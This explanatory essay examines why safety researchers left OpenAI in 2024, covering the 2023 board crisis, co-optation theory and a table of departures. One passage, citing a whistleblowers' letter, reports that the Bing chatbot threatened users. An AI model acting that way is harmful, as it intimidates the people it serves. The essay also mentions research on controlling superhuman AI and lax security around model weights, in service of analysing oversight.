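# The 2024 safety departures from OpenAI: did staff resist co-optation, or did working from inside fail?

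## What did safety researchers hope to achieve inside OpenAI, and what would co-optation look like?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says its goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It has long employed people to work out how such a system might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one, and many of them left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, counted about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, of whom about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

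One might conclude from the departures that OpenAI did not co-opt the researchers who left, or that trying to make an AI company safer from inside does not work. Either could be true without the other. Co-opting the researchers would have meant absorbing them as critics so that they lent OpenAI legitimacy or labour while its course stayed the same. Testing these conclusions requires some idea of what OpenAI was, what the researchers were trying to do there, and how to recognise co-optation.

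### A nonprofit with a company inside it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in commitments from donors. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) justified this unusual form by arguing that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. When it did, OpenAI argued, the world would need a leading lab able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Altman said more bluntly in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that critics of the company's later plans reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

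In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declares that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty (the duty a trustee has to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity. Its most unusual clause for a company commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping another project that shares its values and concern for safety, if that project comes close to AGI first. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge which projects qualified and work out the terms case by case, so the clause was closer to a statement of intent than an enforceable rule. The Charter also includes an argument for building the technology its drafters feared. OpenAI had to be at the frontier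 to shape AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Frontier research needed far more money than donors supplied, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In May 2024, the law professor Peter Salib wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) that most members of the nonprofit's board had no financial stake in the business and that their main responsibility was safe AGI. They could declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, at which point Microsoft and other partners would lose any further right to its technology. They could also hire and fire the chief executive, "at least in theory". Salib added that qualification six months after the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI's *Planning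 for AGI and beyond* even said that the company's structure let it set aside obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

That arrangement no longer exists. After a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and Microsoft holds 27%, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. These ownership stakes do not determine who appoints the company's directors. Before the change, the nonprofit owned only about 2% of the equity but had a right to everything above the cap, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. It gave up that right in exchange for the larger stake and a warrant (an option to acquire more shares) of unspecified value. Whether it came out ahead depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

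Gioino also found in the company's tax filings that its latest mission statement omits safety, which every earlier one had mentioned in some form. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new wording nearly repeats the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI still wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must stay safe and under human control. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University scholar who spotted the change, has a narrower complaint that holds up better. He argues that outsiders will find it harder to hold either the foundation's board or the company's accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Not For Private Gain counted the promise to stop and assist a rival among the commitments that survived the restructuring, but Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that the company left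 it out of the new principles it published in April 2026.

The people who left in 2024 had joined under the older structure, and it gave them some reason to.

### The inside strategy

People in the field use "working from inside" to mean joining an AI company to make its conduct safer, through research, advice or a share in decisions. Salib writes that in 2024 OpenAI offered people with that aim the best AI systems, which safety researchers need to study, along with first-rate colleagues and immense resources. Salib also thought it was the place to work for anyone who wanted to be able to warn others if a truly dangerous system arrived.

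The management seemed to share the worry. In 2023, Altman signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the company promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team that was to find ways to control AI smarter than people. Goldman reported that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers outside OpenAI, thought the fear of AGI was overblown.

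OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turned out. Safety researchers applied the same reasoning to the company, believing they had to work there to influence it.

Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022, described a fairly specific hope to Goldman. OpenAI and the rest of the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI. Companies would then make voluntary commitments about what to do when a system crossed a dangerous threshold, and the results would serve as "inspiration and a template for legislation and regulation". OpenAI called for something similar in *Planning for AGI and beyond*: public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

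Spelled out, the strategy is a chain of four steps, and each rests on assumptions that might not hold.

1. Gain a post. This assumes that the company will be among the first to build AGI, since otherwise influence over it is worth little. It also assumes that the researcher's work reduces the danger by more than it speeds up the race, which is far from obvious. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, co-invented a training technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and Salib notes that the same technique gets credit for making language models useful as chatbots.
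2. Gain information and trust. Safety staff have to know what the company is training and what it plans to release, and colleagues have to take their warnings seriously. The assumption is that managers will not restrict what they see, and that a person can earn trust there without coming round to the majority's opinion.
3. Influence research or decisions. Influence through research takes computing power and time, and then the teams that build products have to use the results. Influence over decisions takes a manager who listens, or a body like the nonprofit board that can overrule managers who don't.
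4. If that fails, speak out or leave. This assumes that the researcher notices the failure, still minds about it, is free to talk, and can find an audience with the power to act.

The second and fourth steps conflict, because colleagues will tell someone less if they suspect that person is ready to go to the press. There is also always a respectable reason to put off the fourth step, because next year's models will be more dangerous and a place near the decisions will matter more. People on the inside can therefore be unable to tell, for a long time, whether they are being patient or failing.

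### Four meanings of co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick introduced the term "co-optation" to the study of organisations in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electric power in the American South. Local institutions could block the agency's work, so it brought them in. Selznick defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to head off threats to its stability or survival (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964).

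Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. An organisation resorts to informal co-optation when particular outsiders have enough power to hurt it, and it then has to make real concessions to them. It uses formal co-optation when it needs to look legitimate or reach the public. The newcomers get titles, duties and a share of the blame, but the existing leaders still make the decisions. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's legacy, describes the same manoeuvre, in which leaders gain legitimacy by inviting others to share power while keeping it themselves. At an AI company, the difference depends on things like whether the safety team can delay a release or only writes the safety report that goes out with it.

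The charge against OpenAI is formal co-optation, but "co-optation" can mean four different things when people apply it to safety staff.

A person's beliefs may drift towards the employer's without anyone intending it. *The Organizational Weapon*, Selznick's study of how communist parties infiltrated other groups, describes a similar danger for the party: in Betz's summary, the infiltrator may come to put the host's interests above the party's. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at an AI company depends on the majority's opinion and people's incentives, so staff end up concluding that the world is better off if their own company wins the race: "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". But a change in beliefs doesn't prove co-optation, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and someone who works with the most advanced models every day may have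 learned something.

Co-optation could also keep researchers quiet without changing their beliefs. *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a political science article about the United Nations Security Council, describes co-optation as a bargain in which the stronger party grants privileges to a potential opponent in return for support and displays of loyalty. The Council had given governments, organisations and academics who first objected to one of its resolutions reasons not to challenge it. A well-paid job with access to unreleased models is also a privilege. Kokotajlo also spoke of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on attempts to publish research about the risks of AGI, which would silence researchers through pressure rather than reward.

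The third sense concerns what the company gains from employing a person, whatever that person thinks or says. Salib observes that the Superalignment team was supposed to show that OpenAI took danger seriously. Having a famous safety researcher on staff reassures recruits, legislators and journalists. The company also benefits from the researchers' work. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of stopping today's models from writing malware or explaining bioweapons came from people whose real concern was AGI.

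Finally, a company can grant a group's demands on paper only. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, an article on gender-equality work in Austrian universities, borrows a definition in which opponents take over the content of a movement's discourse "while subverting its intent". A promised budget that never arrives would fit this definition, as would a safety committee whose advice nobody has to follow. This kind of co-optation happens to a group and its programme, and can occur even if every member behaves impeccably.

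Someone can escape the first kind of co-optation completely and still be subject to the third the whole time. In an invented case, a researcher joins an AI company convinced that it should not release a certain kind of model without outside testing. Five years later she still believes this and argues for it at every meeting. Meanwhile, the company has named her in testimony to legislators as proof that it takes the danger seriously, her method for controlling models has made the product easier to sell, and none of her objections has delayed a release. If she now resigns, the company can no longer point to her as a member of staff, but it keeps her method and what it gained from her five years there.

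Guevara Fino (2025) reports in *The Inner Struggle* that some scholars distrust the concept of co-optation because it raises questions of authenticity and involves judging activists morally in terms remote from their own experience. Guevara Fino would still keep morality in the analysis. Separating the four senses of co-optation partly answers the scholars' objection. Only the first two might concern a person's character. The third and fourth describe what an organisation does with people and their demands, and both can happen to a person of perfect integrity.

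### Exit, voice and loyalty

The other way to interpret the departures comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

Voice conveys more information than exit. In an example from Lowenstein (2025), a restaurant customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has sent a clear message, though she may ignore it. If the customer just stops coming, nobody can be sure that the hamburger was the reason. Exit also rules out using voice later, while someone who has complained can still leave. Employees are a partial exception because they can resign and then talk to a newspaper, but they lose the kind of voice the inside strategy was meant to secure, in the meetings where the company makes decisions.

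Loyalty keeps dissatisfied people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. In Hirschman's scheme it is as much a calculation as a feeling. The loyal member expects that over time "the right turns will more than balance the wrong ones", in words that Zhang quotes in a review of the book. Loyalty can also delay exit too long. Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI, but told Goldman that he had thought about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 "and in retrospect, I should have just done it". Outsiders find such a delay hard to interpret. Adelman's *Listen Closely* begins with General James Mattis, who served Donald Trump as defence secretary for two years while profoundly disagreeing with his foreign policy, and then resigned. His resignation does not show whether he had restrained the president or lent him credibility.

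Hirschman's assumptions about exit and voice need changing for this case. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had generally treated exit as involving no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, and voice as the more demanding option. That fits a shopper choosing detergent, but a safety researcher who left OpenAI gave up a large income and, more important for the inside strategy, access to the models and colleagues. A researcher might therefore have stayed out of loyalty, out of hope, or just because leaving meant giving up too much.

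Exit and voice also affect each other. A threat to leave makes managers more likely to heed a complaint, provided they believe the person would really go and would be hard to replace. Sutskever and Leike could make such a threat because both had skills that, as Salib notes, went well beyond safety work. But resigning uses up the threat and removes a critic. Zhang infers from Hirschman's examples that the most talented members leave first, because they can move most easily, and that the group they leave behind then has less chance to hear what is wrong. At OpenAI, this would mean that each departure weakened the remaining safety staff, unless it frightened the company into listening to them.

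### What the two claims predict

If the leavers were resisting co-optation, their views should have stayed where they were on arrival or moved away from the company's, while the views of those who remained should have moved towards it. They should have left when OpenAI did something they had earlier said they would not accept, even if leaving then cost them money. Their explanations should also be specific and public, in words the company would not have chosen, because a leaver who says nothing could still be keeping a bargain to stay silent. Departures that followed good offers from elsewhere, with warm farewells and no complaint, would count against the claim. So would stayers who shared the leavers' views, and there may have been some, since Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI. Even if the evidence matched perfectly, it would mostly bear on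 the first two senses of co-optation, and we would learn little about how the company had used a person's name and work before they resigned.

If instead the inside strategy had failed, the people who left ought to include those with the most access, such as team leaders and co-founders, whose experience tests the strategy better than that of a junior researcher with no influence. They should have left after specific attempts at influence failed, and they should be able to say why those attempts failed, for example because they never received computing power, or because managers withheld information or overruled their advice.

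The fourth step complicates this, because leaving and speaking out were part of the plan. A researcher who leaves and uses inside knowledge to change the law has completed the plan. Kokotajlo's own verdict was mixed. He thought OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill was "in some sense" a betrayal of the 2022 plan, but also that he had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference.

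Salib drew a much firmer conclusion. He argued that people who believe the danger is deadly serious would leave the best place to work on it only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety research. The argument is strong as long as OpenAI was the best place. If a rival could offer comparable models and more say in how to use them, the same people would have had a reason to leave even if OpenAI was still committed to safety research. Where they went next is therefore also evidence. Someone who resigns from OpenAI and joins another AI company's safety team has lost faith in OpenAI, but is trying again to work on safety from inside a company.

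## What did the November 2023 board crisis show about the safety staff's power?

When safety researchers at OpenAI could not persuade a manager, only the nonprofit's board had the authority to overrule that manager. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Goldman describes those three as the directors focused on AGI safety.

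### Four votes out of six

The board had six members. Altman sat on it with two other founders: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, who also co-led the Superalignment team. The other three did not work for the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner worked at a policy research centre, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

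Much of what we know about Altman's dismissal comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and the jury sided with OpenAI, but Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, testified that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

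The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but for a long time nobody had the votes to use it. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the resulting 52-page document only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

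### From Friday to Wednesday

The board voted to fire Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and told him on a video call the next day, minutes before it told everyone else. Its public statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" and gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning either.

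At a company meeting that Friday, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether Altman's dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript cited by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither.

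The executives also argued that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, which would go against the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The Charter gives her answer some support because it puts humanity ahead of the company, but her answer infuriated people who had spent years building OpenAI. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were "definitely" not those circumstances.

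Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors as far more supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate their return, but the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

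Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new subsidiary. On Monday Murati, Lightcap and colleagues wrote to the board that they might resign and join them, and that Microsoft had assured them of a position for every OpenAI employee. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that all the directors resign after appointing two new "lead independent directors". By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, was the twelfth name on the letter.

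Altman returned on Wednesday. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. Fortune (2023) reported that people considered both newcomers more investor-friendly. Semafor reported that Altman and Brockman gave up their demand for board seats and that Altman agreed to an independent investigation. These concessions had little lasting effect on Altman, because in March 2024 the investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and he rejoined the board.

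### Was the dispute about safety?

Semafor's source, who knew about the negotiations, denied that the board had acted because OpenAI's technology was dangerous or advancing too fast. Later testimony mostly fits that account. Toner told the court that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). McCauley listed similar concerns and added that senior managers had been complaining to the board. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

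I would not conclude that safety had nothing to do with it, though.

Directors who never see the models depend on the chief executive for an accurate account of how the company tests those models. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes two failures of this kind. Toner learned that a safety committee had given only one of the approvals in question, and Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's consent. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise a lot. They were arguing about whether they could oversee the company at all, which they had to settle before they could overrule it on any particular model.

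Their evidence was weaker than one might expect from a 52-page document. Sutskever said most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had accused Altman of lying about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but conceded in the deposition that he had known about the matter only second-hand. He also had not spoken to several people the document named as witnesses. He said none of this had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

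The staff saw none of the document that week. Murati and her colleagues complained in their letter that the board had never given any written evidence for its allegations. Murati herself had supplied the evidence, and Ilya Sutskever, who also signed the letter, had compiled it.

### Who signed

One version of the letter lists 667 names, about 80 fewer than Monday's total. They include many people who worked on safety or policy: Sutskever, his co-founder John Schulman, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, Steven Adler, Pavel Izmailov and Todor Markov. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young member of the Superalignment team, are not on it.

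Goldman's article on the departures names ten safety researchers, apart from Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had left by August 2024. Only three of the ten are among the 667 signatories, who made up 87% of the company. This exaggerates the gap, because some people signed later, including Steven Bills, one of the ten. When the list reached 702 names, or 91% of staff, it included five of the nine people still at OpenAI who had worked on a paper that used one language model to explain the neurons of another. The four who had not signed were Leike, Saunders, Leo Gao and Jeff Wu. These groups are small, but safety researchers seem to have been slower to sign than their colleagues.

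Employees could decline to sign the letter without siding with the board. Leike posted that week that he thought the directors should resign. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought so too, because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. That is not quite fair to the signatories, who asked for two independent directors but attached no conditions to Altman's return.

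Aschenbrenner also said that he had refused to sign "despite pressure", and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that he was one of very few who had not signed. He said that when OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, a lawyer first asked what he had been doing during the board crisis and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI gave other reasons for firing him, so the questions do not prove that he was fired for refusing to sign, but they suggest that managers still had the crisis in mind. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had her own decision to defend, but a public list with 23 names missing would have made the holdouts easy to identify.

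### Money, loyalty and the fear of collapse

An unflattering reading of the signatures is that loyalty and equity outweighed employees' safety commitments. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Their salaries were at less risk, because Microsoft had promised everyone a job and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay.

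Sutskever had more at stake than almost anyone. He testified in May 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. Both figures date from years after the crisis, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what the stake was worth in 2023. He said he had not worried about losing it. His conduct gives that some support, since someone concerned mainly with the value of his shares would probably not have spent a year preparing to remove the chief executive.

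The signers who have explained themselves under oath give a different reason. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who later worked on the AGI Readiness team, told the jury she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her fear was reasonable once Microsoft had made its offer. If Altman had not returned, the same researchers might have built the same systems inside an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit board above them.

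The effort to save OpenAI was somewhat circular, however. The company was in danger of collapse because its employees were threatening to leave, and each person who signed the letter to save it made that threat more believable. No individual could change this by refusing. If 700 colleagues had already signed, one refusal would not have kept OpenAI together, and it would have made that person one of the few who had not signed.

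For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of anyone's convictions. Suppose 80% of committed safety researchers would sign such a letter, and 98% of everyone else. If 30 of the 770 staff were such researchers, about 21 people would refuse, close to the 23 who had not signed by Monday night. On these invented figures, a committed researcher is ten times as likely to refuse as anyone else, so a refusal is evidence of commitment, but most committed researchers still sign.

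Some signers' later actions also count against the view that they signed out of greed. Adler, Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Anish Tondwalkar all signed in 2023, and all four signed a 2025 open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control, Fortune reported. They had left the company by then, so the 2025 letter is better evidence of what they believed than of what they would have risked as employees. Fear of collapse probably explains the safety researchers' signatures better than greed does, but outsiders can't separate the two motives, and people with valuable shares have a financial reason to find the fear convincing.

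### What was left of the board's power

The staff letter is a very clear example of Hirschman's credible threat to leave, except that it worked against the board and in favour of the chief executive. Microsoft had left staff with little to lose by leaving. It could take that risk because Nadella, who testified that "we have agency," believed Microsoft would keep a position in the technology even if OpenAI collapsed.

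The safety researchers could not have made a threat of that size, because there were only about 30 of them, or 4% of the staff, and they were divided. Even if all 30 had threatened to resign unless the dismissal stood, more than 700 people would have been threatening to resign unless it was reversed.

The board could dismiss a chief executive only if the staff and the main investor would accept it, and the next board would know that. No amount of preparation would have removed the share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire everyone. Still, the directors would surely have done better if they had interviewed the witnesses, warned Microsoft and published their reasons, though some of that was hard to do in secret. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

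Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Kokotajlo had begun to doubt the company before the crisis, but he told Goldman that the removal of the safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". It felt to him as though Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" ever since, while people who worked on AGI safety lost influence. He acknowledged that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes, though the change in the board's membership is a matter of record. His regret at not leaving sooner is understandable, because he had stayed through the one serious attempt to overrule Altman, and it had left the safety staff with fewer allies. He resigned in April 2024, and Sutskever, who never returned to work after the crisis, followed in May.

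## Who left in 2024, what did they say, and was it more than ordinary turnover?

William Saunders resigned before either of them, on 15 February 2024. He had managed four people on the Superalignment team who studied what the internal features of a language model do. By the end of the year, at least 20 more people who had worked on safety or AI policy had gone. OpenAI dismissed two of them, and the others left by choice.

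Some of these exits became public long after they happened. Saunders didn't announce his until May, on a forum where he posts as William_S. The April dates in the table below come from a reader's timeline beneath his post. Steven Adler didn't announce his departure until January 2025. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* also names Ryan Lowe and Carroll Wainwright, but the table omits them because their departure dates are too vague. Lowe had left by May, and Wainwright left between mid-May and mid-November.

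| Date (2024) | Who | How they left | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders, Superalignment manager | Resigned | "No comment" at first; later, lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI |
| 11 April | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, researchers | Dismissed | OpenAI accused both of leaking; Aschenbrenner disputes it |
| April, public by the 18th | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly |
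| April | Cullen O'Keefe, policy and legal work | Left | A research post elsewhere |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment | Resigned | A personal project |
| 14 May, last day 16 May | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | Resigned | Disagreement over priorities; too little support for safety |
| 14 May, public on 22 May | Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Resigned | Concerns about safety, accountability and transparency |
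| 5 August (announced) | John Schulman, co-founder and head of alignment | Resigned | Hands-on alignment research at Anthropic |
| By 26 August | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov, researchers | Left | Goldman listed names, not reasons |
| 23 October, last day 25 October | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Resigned | Limits on publishing; independence |
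| Early November | Lilian Weng, vice-president of research and safety | Resigned | Transformer reported none |
| 13 November | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | Resigned | Harder to trust that his work would do good |
| Late in the year | Rosie Campbell, AGI Readiness team | Resigned | OpenAI had dissolved her team |
| Late in the year, public on 27 January 2025 | Steven Adler, safety lead | Resigned | Fear of the pace of AI development |

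### The two heads of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Leike's full announcement was "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*).

Three days later he explained his resignation. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He had then argued with its leaders for a long time about the company's priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted "shiny products" in the headline of their report, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

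Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power. He also thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attack and effects on society. He did not think the company was on course to get these right. He did not mention Altman, and he told the remaining staff that he believed they could change the culture and was counting on them.

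Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and was willing to delay releases to meet its safety bar. They did not address the complaint about computing power.

Leike was an executive and led a team that OpenAI had publicly promised to support. He was as well placed as anyone to influence the company through research, but he said he had tried and failed to change its priorities. One can still doubt his judgement of what those priorities should have been, since a head of alignment will usually think alignment deserves more money, and outsiders had no way to check how the company weighed his requests against others.

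Sutskever's farewell was very different. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he trusted Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist, to lead the company to AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Hetzner took this to mean that Sutskever was not leaving because of concern about safety.

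Sutskever's farewell is difficult to take at face value. Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman, whom he accused of persistent lying, and in 2026 he stood by the accusation in court. He was probably being courteous to people he had worked with for almost a decade, and he was also keeping a very valuable stake in the company he was praising, though he may have regained his confidence in 2024 and lost it again later. But the testimony doesn't establish why he left. He distrusted his chief executive, had lost his seat on the board and had not been back to work for six months, so he might well have wanted his own laboratory whatever he thought about safety. Anyone who counts him among those who left over safety has to rely on what he did in November 2023, because he didn't give safety as a reason when he resigned.

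### Kokotajlo and Saunders

Kokotajlo wrote in his profile on a discussion forum that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He was predicting that OpenAI would act badly later, when its systems would be more dangerous, not claiming that it had already caused a disaster.

His forecast depended partly on timing. He told Goldman in August that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". If AGI had seemed 30 years away, a company with bad habits would have had time to correct them, and someone inside might have helped. He also said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish.

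Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though by his account refusing put at risk shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. That makes it hard to believe he was leaving for other reasons and invented a principled one.

Saunders took longer to explain himself. In May, when readers of his forum post asked why he had resigned and why he was writing about it now, he answered "No comment." Several readers guessed that a contract prevented him from saying more, or even from disclosing that the contract existed.

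By July Saunders was talking freely. He told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that during his three years at OpenAI he had sometimes asked himself whether its path was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* quotes him as saying he resigned because he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". People had called the Titanic unsinkable, and it carried too few lifeboats. Apollo also had serious failures, but the programme had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home. Saunders accepted that nobody could develop AGI with zero risk. He wanted the company to take every reasonable step to prevent harm, but thought it was putting new products first.

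In September, Saunders gave the Senate a more exact account. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that he resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He credited the company with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly prioritized releasing models over testing them rigorously. He also testified that, for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is more useful than the Titanic comparison because it is first-hand and someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it.

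In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) also sent a joint letter, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, to California's governor and legislative leaders. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had left because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly" develop them. Their examples included the early release of GPT-4 in India, a major security breach, and the Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology and had threatened users. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but attributed that to the limits of existing systems rather than to the company's precautions.

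In their August letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo were asking for a law that OpenAI opposed, so they chose evidence that helped their case. Some of that evidence also came too late to explain their resignations. They cited Leike's statement of May 2024, made after both had resigned, and the dismissal of a colleague over security, which happened after Saunders had left. The letter is best read as their case against OpenAI in August rather than an account of why they resigned, though its central claim about trust matches what Kokotajlo had been saying since April.

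There is no such early record for Saunders. The events of the spring and summer may have influenced his explanation, and nobody can compare it with what he thought in February. His case does show that a safety researcher could leave with serious complaints and say nothing about them for months.

### What the others gave as their reasons

Of the 21 people in the table, Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Krueger and Ngo blamed OpenAI's conduct for their decision to leave. Krueger and Ngo did so in more guarded terms.

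Krueger resigned a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She said she had decided independently and shared their concerns, according to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), although Sutskever had expressed none in public. Her own concerns were mostly about how OpenAI governed itself. She wanted better decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement, and more care in how the company used its technology. She also wanted it to do more about inequality, rights and the environment, which rarely appear in arguments about AI escaping human control.

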